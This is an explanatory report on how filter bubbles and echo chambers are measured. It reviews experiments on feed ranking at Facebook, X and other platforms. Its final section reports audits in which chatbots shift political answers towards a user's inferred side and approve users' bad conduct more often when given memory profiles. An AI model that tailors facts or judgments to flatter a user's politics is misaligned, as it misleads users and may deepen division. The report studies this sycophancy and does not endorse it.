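Entropy, H, is measured in bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equally read sources that would have the same entropy. Ten equally read sources have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which gives ten effective sources. Suppose instead that one source accounts for 91% of a person's reading and nine others for 1% each. The large source contributes 0.91 × 0.136 = 0.124 bits, and each small one contributes 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 bits. The total is 0.72 bits, or about 1.65 effective sources, although the person still reads ten.

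Entropy does not account for the viewpoints of sources. Ten equally read conservative sites score 3.32 bits, while two equally read newspapers with opposing politics score 1 bit. Researchers can also apply the formula to topics, or to the claims in a chatbot's answers. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025) uses topic entropy alongside a "click repeat rate", the share of simulated clicks that fall in categories the user has favoured before. The paper treats repeated clicks on familiar topics as a sign of opinion polarisation. That inference is too strong, because the rate does not record which viewpoints the user reads. Someone who reads only about politics, but from every side, would have a high repeat rate, while someone who reads one party's commentary on a succession of new subjects would have a low one.

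A third approach measures the distance between a user's views and the content shown, which avoids a problem with cut-offs. Under the Facebook labels, a user at 0.51 is conservative, so a source at 0.95 counts as like-minded and one at 0.40 as cross-cutting, although the second is much closer to her position. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places users and content in a shared ideological space. Its measure combines how closely the content a user sees matches her beliefs with how diverse that content is.

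Diversity needs to be measured because two sets of posts can have the same average position but different spreads. Suppose two users both have a position of 0.7. One sees only posts at 0.7, and the other sees equal numbers of posts at 0.4 and 1.0. The average post position is 0.7 for both, so its distance from each user's position is zero, but the variance is 0 for the first user and 0.09 for the second.

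The researcher also needs an estimate of the user's views that is independent of what the user reads. If the estimate is the average slant of her reading, her distance from that average will always be zero. Hartmann and colleagues warn of similar circular reasoning in network studies, where researchers may infer people's politics from their connections and then use those politics to explain the connections.

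### Random walk controversy

Other measures use the structure of a network. Random walk controversy is based on how easily someone who follows links at random would cross from one side of a discussion to the other. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, calculated it for Twitter as follows:

1. They collected posts on a topic and linked two users if there were at least two retweets between them.
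2. They used an algorithm to divide the users into two sides, X and Y, with few links between them.
3. They marked the users with the most links on each side as its leading voices.
4. They picked a side at random, started from a random user there, and followed links at random until they reached a leading voice on either side. They repeated this many times.

Let P_XX be the share of walks ending on side X that also began there, and P_YX the share that began on side Y. P_YY and P_XY are the equivalent shares for walks ending on side Y. Then

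RWC = P_XX × P_YY − P_YX × P_XY

If walks stay on their own side 80% of the time, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. P_XX and P_YX add to 1, as do P_YY and P_XY, so the formula reduces to P_XX + P_YY − 1. A score of 1 means no walk crosses, and 0 means crossing is as likely as staying.

The choice of links can change how polarised a network appears. Conover and colleagues, cited by Garimella and colleagues, found a sharp partisan split in a network of retweets but not in a network of mentions, which people can use to address opponents. The method also assumes two sides, which suits a two-party country better than one with several large parties.

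A network can score high without any real division. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) tested eight structural measures and found that all of them gave high scores to random networks resembling typical real ones. The algorithm in step 2 always produces two sides, even if there are no camps. When most users have only two or three links, it can usually find a boundary that few links cross. Very popular accounts can raise the score further, because a walk that starts near one is likely to end there.

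To correct for this, Salloum and colleagues rewired each network at random while keeping every user's number of links the same. They divided the rewired network into two sides again, calculated its score, and repeated the process. They then subtracted the average rewired score from the real one:

| Twitter discussion | Real score | Average rewired score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK election debate, 2015 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
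| #translaw, Finnish election, 2019 | 0.68 | 0.74 | −0.06 |

The Finnish network scores slightly lower than chance would produce, although it looks more divided on the raw scores. A second version of the correction divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewired scores, to show how unusual the real score is.

Salloum and colleagues then checked whether the measures could identify polarised discussions among 203 Twitter networks that researchers had labelled by hand. The correction improved the measures' scores by 38% to 220%, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Every corrected measure did better than the best uncorrected one. Most of the labels came from reading samples of tweets, and neither the labels nor the measures are a definitive standard for polarisation. The test therefore shows that the two agree more closely after the correction.

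### Collecting the data

Each way of collecting data leaves out part of what reaches people.

| Data | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | What a platform recommends after controlled behaviour | How real people choose, and the friends they have |
| Browser extensions and tracking software | Pages that participants open across many sites | Phone apks and other devices without the software, and people who decline to take part |
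| Platform logs | What one platform showed its users | Other platforms, television and conversation |
| Public posts and reposts | Who publicly endorses or answers whom | People who read without posting |
| Surveys | Media use online and offline, along with opinions | What people forget or misreport |

Test accounts are especially useful for separating the algorithm's effects from the user's choices, because the researcher decides what each account clicks on. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Whittaker and colleagues in which YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme content, but Reddit's and Gab's did not. The experiment can't show how many real users would have watched the recommended videos.

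Surveys can cover every kind of news source, from newspapers to social media. But *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* warns that people overreport their news use because following the news seems admirable. People also struggle to remember what they read online, particularly when they reached it through a search engine or social network. Even a good questionnaire can ask about only a handful of outlets, so it will miss small partisan sites.

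Public posts overrepresent active users, and researchers often remove the least active ones to reduce noise. Jiang, Ren and Ferrara (2021), in *Social Media Polarization and Echo Chambers in the Context of COVID-19*, kept only links with at least two retweets and dropped users with fewer than ten connections. They found that echo chambers were prevalent among the remaining 232,000 US users, especially on the right, but this is weak evidence about people who rarely retweet. The kind of data also affects who seems to be at risk. Surveys reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues suggest that politically engaged people are less likely to be in echo chambers, whereas studies of online activity link more engagement to stronger echo chambers.

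Platform logs can record what people saw even if they don't remember or mention it, but access depends on the company, and researchers still have to decide which content to count. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that over 80% of political content came from sources that were not explicitly political, so a study that followed only political pages would miss most of it.

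### How common bubbles are

Of the 129 studies in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The studies differed in what they measured. Supporting studies typically mapped networks and found clusters of like-minded users, while studies that found little support more often examined everything people read and watched, and found that people encountered other views. Both results could be true of someone who reposts only like-minded users but also watches the evening news. Many of the studies (54) covered the United States, and support was more common in studies from the US and the UK than in those from Germany, France and the Netherlands.

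Even within a single dataset, the share of people in an information bubble depends on how a bubble is defined. Nyhan and colleagues used logs covering US adults on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user received 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About 51% of users were in a bubble if that means a feed that is at least half like-minded, but only 20.6% were if it means more than three-quarters. Political content made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

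*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023) covers the same platform and election, but its findings are more worrying. Using data on 208 million US users, it found high ideological segregation in political news, which increased from the news people could have seen to the news they saw, and again to the news they engaged with. The two studies are compatible because the other study measured the mix of sources in each person's whole feed, while this one measured how far liberals and conservatives saw different political news. Someone's feed could consist mostly of family photographs, while the few political stories in it were seen almost entirely by liberals or almost entirely by conservatives.

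Television may produce more bubbles than websites. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, tracked Americans' television viewing and computer browsing from 2016 to 2019. They counted people as segregated if they spent at least half of their news time in a month on partisan sources from one side. About 17% of adults met this standard through television and 4% online. With a threshold of 75% and a shorter list of partisan sources, the figures fell to about 9% and 1%. The online figures exclude news read on phones and are shares of all adults, so they are not directly comparable with the shares of Facebook users.

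Muise and colleagues also found that most online bubbles were brief. Only 20.6% of people with a left-leaning online news diet still had one the next month, and only 1.9% after six months. For right-leaning diets, the figures were 29.1% and 6.3%. Partisan television diets lasted much longer. Research summarised in *Novelty in News Search* suggests that fears about search engines are also overstated, and that search can increase the variety of news sources people use.

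### Narrow feeds and changed opinions

A narrow feed may result from someone's opinions without affecting them further. Maya preferred like-minded accounts because she already agreed with them. Nyhan and colleagues note that people with extreme views are more likely to consume like-minded content. Online groups can also reflect divisions that began elsewhere. Hartmann and colleagues cite research by Bastos and colleagues that linked Brexit echo chambers on social media to geography and offline communities.

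Nyhan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they cut like-minded content by about a third for three months. They found no measurable change in any of eight attitude measures, including affective polarisation.

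## Whether feed ranking polarises its users

The Facebook experiment that cut like-minded content by a third tested one step in a longer argument. The claim that feed ranking polarises people rests on three premises:

1. Ranking narrows or skews what people see, compared with the feed they would otherwise have.
2. What people see changes their opinions or feelings.
3. Those changes push political groups further apart.

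A feed can satisfy some of these conditions without polarising anyone. It might be heavily skewed but change nobody's opinions, or move everyone's opinions equally in the same direction.

### What ranking adds and removes

Researchers usually compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. On Facebook, the chronological feeds showed more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content. On both platforms, they also showed more political and untrustworthy content than the ranked feeds did.

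X's algorithm skewed feeds more clearly than it narrowed them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recorded the first 100 posts in both versions of the feed for several hundred American users in 2023. They labelled the posts with a language model, and some posts fall into more than one category.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
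|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, slightly more than the 5.4% in their chronological ones. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 54.2% and 52.4%. However, the algorithm boosted posts by activists from the user's own side more than posts by activists from the other side, which a measure of cross-cutting content alone would not show.

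The evidence for filter bubbles is weaker on YouTube. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect of YouTube's recommender using automated test accounts, which they call "counterfactual bots". Gauthier and colleagues count this among several studies that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube or Google Search. N. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendations had limited polarising effects on opinions. However, their participants used a simulated platform, and people may behave differently on the real one.

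### The null results of 2020

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram tested whether changing a real feed changes political attitudes. Meta, which owns both platforms, ran them with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis. Meta could not block publication.

The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms, but Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation or political knowledge over three months. Some critics of Facebook, including the whistleblower Frances Haugen, had suggested a chronological feed as a remedy, but Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concluded that it may not be an improvement.

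Nyhan and colleagues changed the feed more selectively. For 23,377 users, they compared the normal feed with one that ranked all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw (about 143 posts a day) and 36.2% of what the treated group saw (about 92). Content from sources on the other side filled only part of the gap, rising from 20.7% to 27.9%, while content from sources with no clear lean rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. Treated users also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

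The null result was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any of the eight attitude measures. Two related experiments, one limiting reshared posts and the other removing political advertisements, found no effect on polarisation either.

These results are strong evidence against a quick, large effect from the mix of sources, but much weaker evidence about the effect of Facebook as a whole. Politics made up a small part of most people's feeds, and Facebook was only one of their sources of election news. Most participants had also used the platform for years, so any earlier influence on their opinions would have been present in both groups. Nyhan and colleagues add that cutting like-minded content might reduce polarisation less than adding it would increase polarisation. They could not test this because, for ethical reasons, they only cut such content.

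### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues could test both directions because X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one. They ran the study without X's involvement, recruiting active American users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. Of the 4,965 who finished the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

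The design produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who left it with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
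|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none of those in the last column are. The 4.7-point rise covers issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Across all the questions on policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction.

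Switching feed ranking off did not move opinion back. The estimated shift was 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes an equal and opposite shift of −0.12. Too few participants in one experiment therefore cannot alone explain the difference between the two.

The proposed explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds after a return to chronological order. To check this, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people in both groups and found that posts from conservative accounts were 9 points more common for those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm. If this explanation is right, people who had used the algorithm for years already followed the accounts it promoted, so leaving it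 changed little. This could also help explain the null result for Facebook's chronological feed.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the overall sample size suggests. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed allowed the researchers to see which accounts they followed. People who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to an algorithm. In this study, they were slightly older than other participants, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Nobody in the study was new to X, so the researchers did not observe how a typical user first builds up a list of accounts.

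Affective polarisation did not change in either experiment. Gauthier and colleagues combined it with party loyalty in one index, and switching the algorithm on changed that index by −0.004 standard deviations. But the parties may still have moved further apart on policy, because the rightward shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The sample was too small to test this difference between the parties reliably.

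A feed can also shift users towards conservative positions without being designed to. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that a system built to maximise attention will amplify whatever political content already engages users, which could favour a different side in another country. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

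### Moving hostile posts up or down

The experiments described so far varied whose posts people saw, or replaced the whole algorithm. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) instead varied how much hostility people saw. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted a user's X feed before it appeared on screen. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight features counted as hostile.

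The study ran for ten days in summer 2024, and the extension altered feeds only in the last seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the user's politics from other participants' feeds and added them to the user's own. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

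People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree feeling thermometer (interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder (interval −4.79 to −0.17). Both results only just reached statistical significance, but it is reassuring that the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Short surveys placed in the feed showed the same pattern. In these surveys, people also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more when they saw more. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey.

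Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment but rose by only 23% in the second. The experiments don't establish whether adding a hostile post has more effect than removing one. The estimates suggest that it does, which would fit the asymmetry that Nyhan and colleagues suspected, but the intervals are too wide to be sure, and the added posts may have differed from those the extension removed.

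This study shows that the second and third premises can hold together, since what a feed contains can make people colder towards the other party. It does not show that X's own ranking has this effect, because neither group used a chronological feed. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that ranking by engagement probably already amplifies hostile posts, since political posts received more engagement than other posts. But among political posts, hostile ones received no more engagement than moderate ones. Their data are therefore better evidence that such ranking amplifies political posts in general than that it singles out hostile ones.

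The results also come only from people who identified as Democrats or Republicans, used X in a desktop browser and had a feed in which at least 5% of posts were about politics or social issues. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it could not measure how long the warmer feelings lasted.

### Five alternative rankers

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment to test whether such effects extend to other platforms and longer periods. They altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which returned an altered list. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking systems or to a control group that kept the platforms' own ranking.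 They chose three of the systems through a competition and added two of their own.

Several of the systems use bridging-based ranking, which favours content likely to appeal to people on opposing sides. An engagement-based feed may rank a post highly because one side loves it, even if the other side finds it offensive. A bridging system requires some approval from both. The rankers worked as follows:

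- **Uprank Bridging** scored posts and comments on six qualities, which were reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. It then moved those with the highest average score up the feed.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** started from the same average and subtracted half the score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half the score for toxicity, such as insults and threats. A post scoring 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity would get 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. It would fall below a milder post that scored 0.4 for bridging and 0 for the rest.
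- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political or social issues. A language model estimated, from 1 to 5, how valuable the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each possible replacement. The lower estimate became the post's score, and it had to be at least 3.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of a feed with posts that defied expectations about each side, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also chose posts where users were likely to agree with the source but not the message, or the reverse.
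- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, matched to topics the user had seen before. It drew half of them from moderate sources and a quarter each from the left and the right, up to a limit of 15% of the feed.

Diverse Approval uses the lower of two scores rather than their average. Suppose one post gets 5 from Democrats and 2 from Republicans, and another gets 3 and 4. Both average 3.5, but Diverse Approval would reject the first and accept the second. The scores are a model's estimates of what partisans value, and the team did not systematically check them against real people.

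The main measure of polarisation combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. The table shows each ranker's effect on this measure, in standard deviations, and on daily time spent. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Minutes on Facebook | Minutes on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
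| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.05 to −0.003. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of around 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant on its own. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from people liking their own party less.

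The result also needs some caution because the study tested ten main outcomes, all named in advance. If none of the rankers had any effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the 5% significance test. All five estimates for polarisation point the same way, which gives the result some support. But the rankers did not significantly change empathy towards the other party, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news stories.

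The effects on time spent matter because a platform is unlikely to adopt a ranking that drives users away. Stray and colleagues report overall changes of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. However, these figures are almost identical to the study's separate estimates for the two Uprank Bridging systems combined, and may not represent all five systems. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. Either way, the changes are small and do not show that a less polarising feed must lose its audience.

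Users' experience did worsen, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index based on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something upsetting. Add News, which produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation, also produced the largest deterioration in this index.

### Small effects and large platforms

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for an individual. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed would be less polarised than about 51% of the control group. Stray and colleagues estimate that American affective polarisation has risen by 0.6 degrees a year over the long term, and conclude that the 1.5-degree change reverses about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison gives a sense of scale but can mislead, because the long-term rise has persisted for decades, while the experiment measured people whose feeds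 were still altered and did not test what happened afterwards.

The same rankers would probably have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use happens. Participants spent an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, so the experiment altered a small part of what they read. Their friends' feeds also stayed the same. If a platform changed its ranking for all its users, less polarised people might share fewer hostile posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently to reach a large audience.

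A wider rollout could also have a weaker effect than the experiment suggests. Writers might learn to imitate the style a bridging system rewards, or users who dislike the new feed might leave for another platform. An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot measure either possibility, or the benefits the researchers expect from a wider rollout.

Drop-out limits the evidence too. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and joined the sample, and 3,739 completed the final survey. People left the treated and control groups at similar rates, so drop-out is less likely to have created the difference between them. But those who stayed may be unusually patient or interested in research, and may respond differently from those who left.

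The sample also had a political skew, as 62% identified with the Democrats or leaned towards them. This seems less of a problem for the main result, because the estimated fall in polarisation was about the same for Democrats (0.026) as for everyone else (0.032). The skew could still matter for other outcomes or in countries where politics divides along different lines.

### Why the results can all be true

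The Facebook experiment cut posts from like-minded sources, which reduced uncivil posts by only about 1.2 a day. The X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts directly, removing about 15 of the roughly 17 the average participant saw each day. The two studies defined hostility differently, but the second reduction was more than ten times the first. The Facebook and X results are what one would expect if insults and contempt affect people's feelings more than the politics of the person posting does.

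X also contains far more politics than Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X. When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. This comparison suggests that much of the effect could have come from X, although the smaller sample makes it uncertain.

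Opinions and feelings can change separately, as the conservative shift on X shows. A feed that makes immigration seem more important may change what people want from government without changing how they feel about their neighbours. Removing insults may change those feelings but not people's policy views. The effect of switching feeds also depends on which feed a user starts with, because someone who leaves an algorithmic feed still follows the accounts they found through it.

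Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies with null results could not rule out very small effects. When users switched on X's algorithm, the interval for the effect on affective polarisation and party loyalty ran from about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations. An effect the size of the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would fit inside that interval, whether positive or negative.

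These experiments support a narrower claim than critics of social media often make. Ranking can skew a feed and shift political opinions, and a feed with more hostile posts can make people dislike the other party more. But on Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers found no measurable difference in affective polarisation between users given the platform's own algorithm and users given a chronological feed. Researchers could run a stronger test by tracking new users from the day they join, before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow, and by changing the feeds of whole groups of friends at once.

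## Chatbots that adapt to the user's opinions

Unlike a feed, a chatbot can write a different answer for each user. If it told left-wing and right-wing users what each group already believed, it could divide people who use the same product and ask the same questions. The argument that personalised chatbots polarise has four steps:

1. The model infers which side the user is on.
2. It shifts its answer towards that side.
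3. The answer changes what the user thinks or feels.
4. Users on opposing sides end up further apart.

Many studies now support the second step, but hardly any have tested the fourth on real users over time.

### What counts as sycophancy

To measure sycophancy, the shift in a model's answers towards what it infers the user believes or wants to hear, researchers keep the question the same, change only what the model knows about the user, and compare the answers. If higher scores mean more right-wing answers, then

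sycophantic shift = average answer to right-leaning users − average answer to left-leaning users

A model that gives everyone the same left-wing answer has a political slant, but its sycophantic shift is zero.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is excessive approval, such as telling someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Perspective sycophancy is excessive mirroring of the user's viewpoint. For example, a model might explain a tax policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would, without ever telling the user that they are right.

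Both definitions depend on the word "excessive", because some adaptation is harmless or useful. A chatbot can adjust its tone to acknowledge someone's worries about immigration and then give the same figures it would give anyone else. A farmer and a nurse who ask about a new budget may need different details first, but the party they vote for doesn't change what the budget contains. And a user who asks for the best conservative case against a carbon tax should get it. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, excluded such requests from its analysis of real conversations because the chatbot was only following instructions.

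Standing preferences are harder to classify. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT should start from the middle but be conservative or "super woke" for users who want that. When a user first asks for this, the chatbot is giving a view on request. Months later, the user may have forgotten that the preference still affects every political answer.

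### Why training and memory can encourage it

Post-training rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. CJR describes a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. In *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, La Banca (2026) quotes the computer scientist Zanoni Dias, who says it is difficult to distinguish pleasing a user from giving a correct answer.

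A chatbot can learn to match each user's politics even if equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing raters are recruited. Suppose each rater chooses the answer that matches their own politics 55% of the time. Across all raters, neither side's answers win more often, so the reward model learns no overall slant. But if the raters' requests reveal their politics, the reward model can predict their choices better by scoring matching answers higher, by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With the penalty β at 0.1, a language model would go from matching the user's side half the time to matching it 88% of the time.

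This calculation shows how training could produce sycophancy, but it doesn't establish what caused it in any particular product. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback can make sycophancy worse. The study itself tested finished models, so it could not identify which stage of training was responsible.

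Memory can strengthen sycophancy by giving the model more information about the user. Users often do not choose what is stored. CJR reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 80 people, in which the system had created 96% of them without a request from the user.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of information. For two weeks, 38 American students used a study chatbot for their everyday requests, making 90 each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts in which other users thought the poster had behaved badly. Each model answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model had generated from that history. The table shows how often the answers failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Changes are in percentage points.

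| Model | No background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Some of the increase may have had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers supplied unrelated conversations instead, approval still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain why they had more effect than the full history. The results for GPT 5.1 suggest that memory does not have to make a model more sycophantic.

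### Whether the model knows the user's side

Jain and colleagues tested the first step by asking two models to describe the same students' politics from two weeks of each student's conversations. GPT 4.1 Mini's descriptions were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's were for 45%. The students then read short explanations of ten areas of US policy, written with and without their conversation history, and rated how close each explanation was to their own views.

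On average, the history made no significant difference. But when a model had described a student's politics very accurately, its explanations were closer to the student's views than when it had declined to guess, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The researchers did not test memory profiles on political questions, so the large increases in the table may not carry over to politics.

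Many political conversations may tell a model little about the user's opinions. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations. Someone who wants help with a tax form may reveal nothing about their views on taxation. Bisbee and colleagues examined several hundred thousand conversations in WildChat, a public collection, and found only 39 users who explicitly called themselves liberal and 3 who called themselves conservative. But people can also reveal their politics through their word choice, and a chatbot with memory can collect such clues over many conversations.

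### How far the answers shift

Most audits skip the first step by telling the model the user's politics. Small tests in 2023 and 2024 found that models echoed the views of invented American and German partisans. The 2026 audits cover many more models and show which cues have the most effect.

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's identity from that of the user's stated opinion. They prepared 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short news item that contained evidence for both sides. Thirteen models commented on each item under four conditions: the user gave no personal information, an identity label such as "Committed Conservatives", a first-person opinion without a label, or both a label and an opinion. Three language models then scored the answers from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

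The label alone, without any stated opinion, moved all thirteen models towards the politics it implied. The gap between rightward and leftward shifts was 15.8 points for Kimi-K2.5 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking almost reversed when the user stated an opinion. Mistral's gap rose to 8.3 points, while Kimi's was −5.2, so Kimi moved away from the user's opinion. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between susceptibility to the label and susceptibility to stated opinions was −0.76. Anyone who tested only stated opinions would wrongly conclude that Kimi resists sycophancy.

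A second cue had less effect than the first. With both cues, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, whereas the separate effects add up to 6.6 to 10.5. The label sometimes outweighed what the user had said. When a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B still moved about 7 points to the right, which looks more like stereotyping than flattery.

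Users may also find it harder to notice a shift caused by a label. A stated opinion raised the share of answers that left out one side's facts from 9% to 28%, but a label raised it only to 20%. One weakness is that the instructions told the model it was writing for a user with a particular background and asked it for an opinion, which could reasonably be read as a request to tailor the answer. The automated scores also correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings in a check of 100 answers.

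Macmillan-Scott and colleagues built POLI-SHIFT, a test covering ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They gave models invented biographies of the user, then asked the same survey questions each time. Eight models gave enough answers to analyse. On a five-point scale, answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect. An audit by Törnberg and Schimmel also found that models' political scores changed with the stated identity of the person asking.

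POLI-SHIFT also tested cues within the question. Replacing "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants", and making similar changes on other topics, shifted answers by an average of 0.74 points across ten models. These changes reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models and 4.2% for commercial ones. Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect (1.14 points). But in the multiple-choice version, the opposing assumptions appeared in separate statements for the model to agree or disagree with, so a model that tended to agree with any statement would produce a large gap without changing its position.

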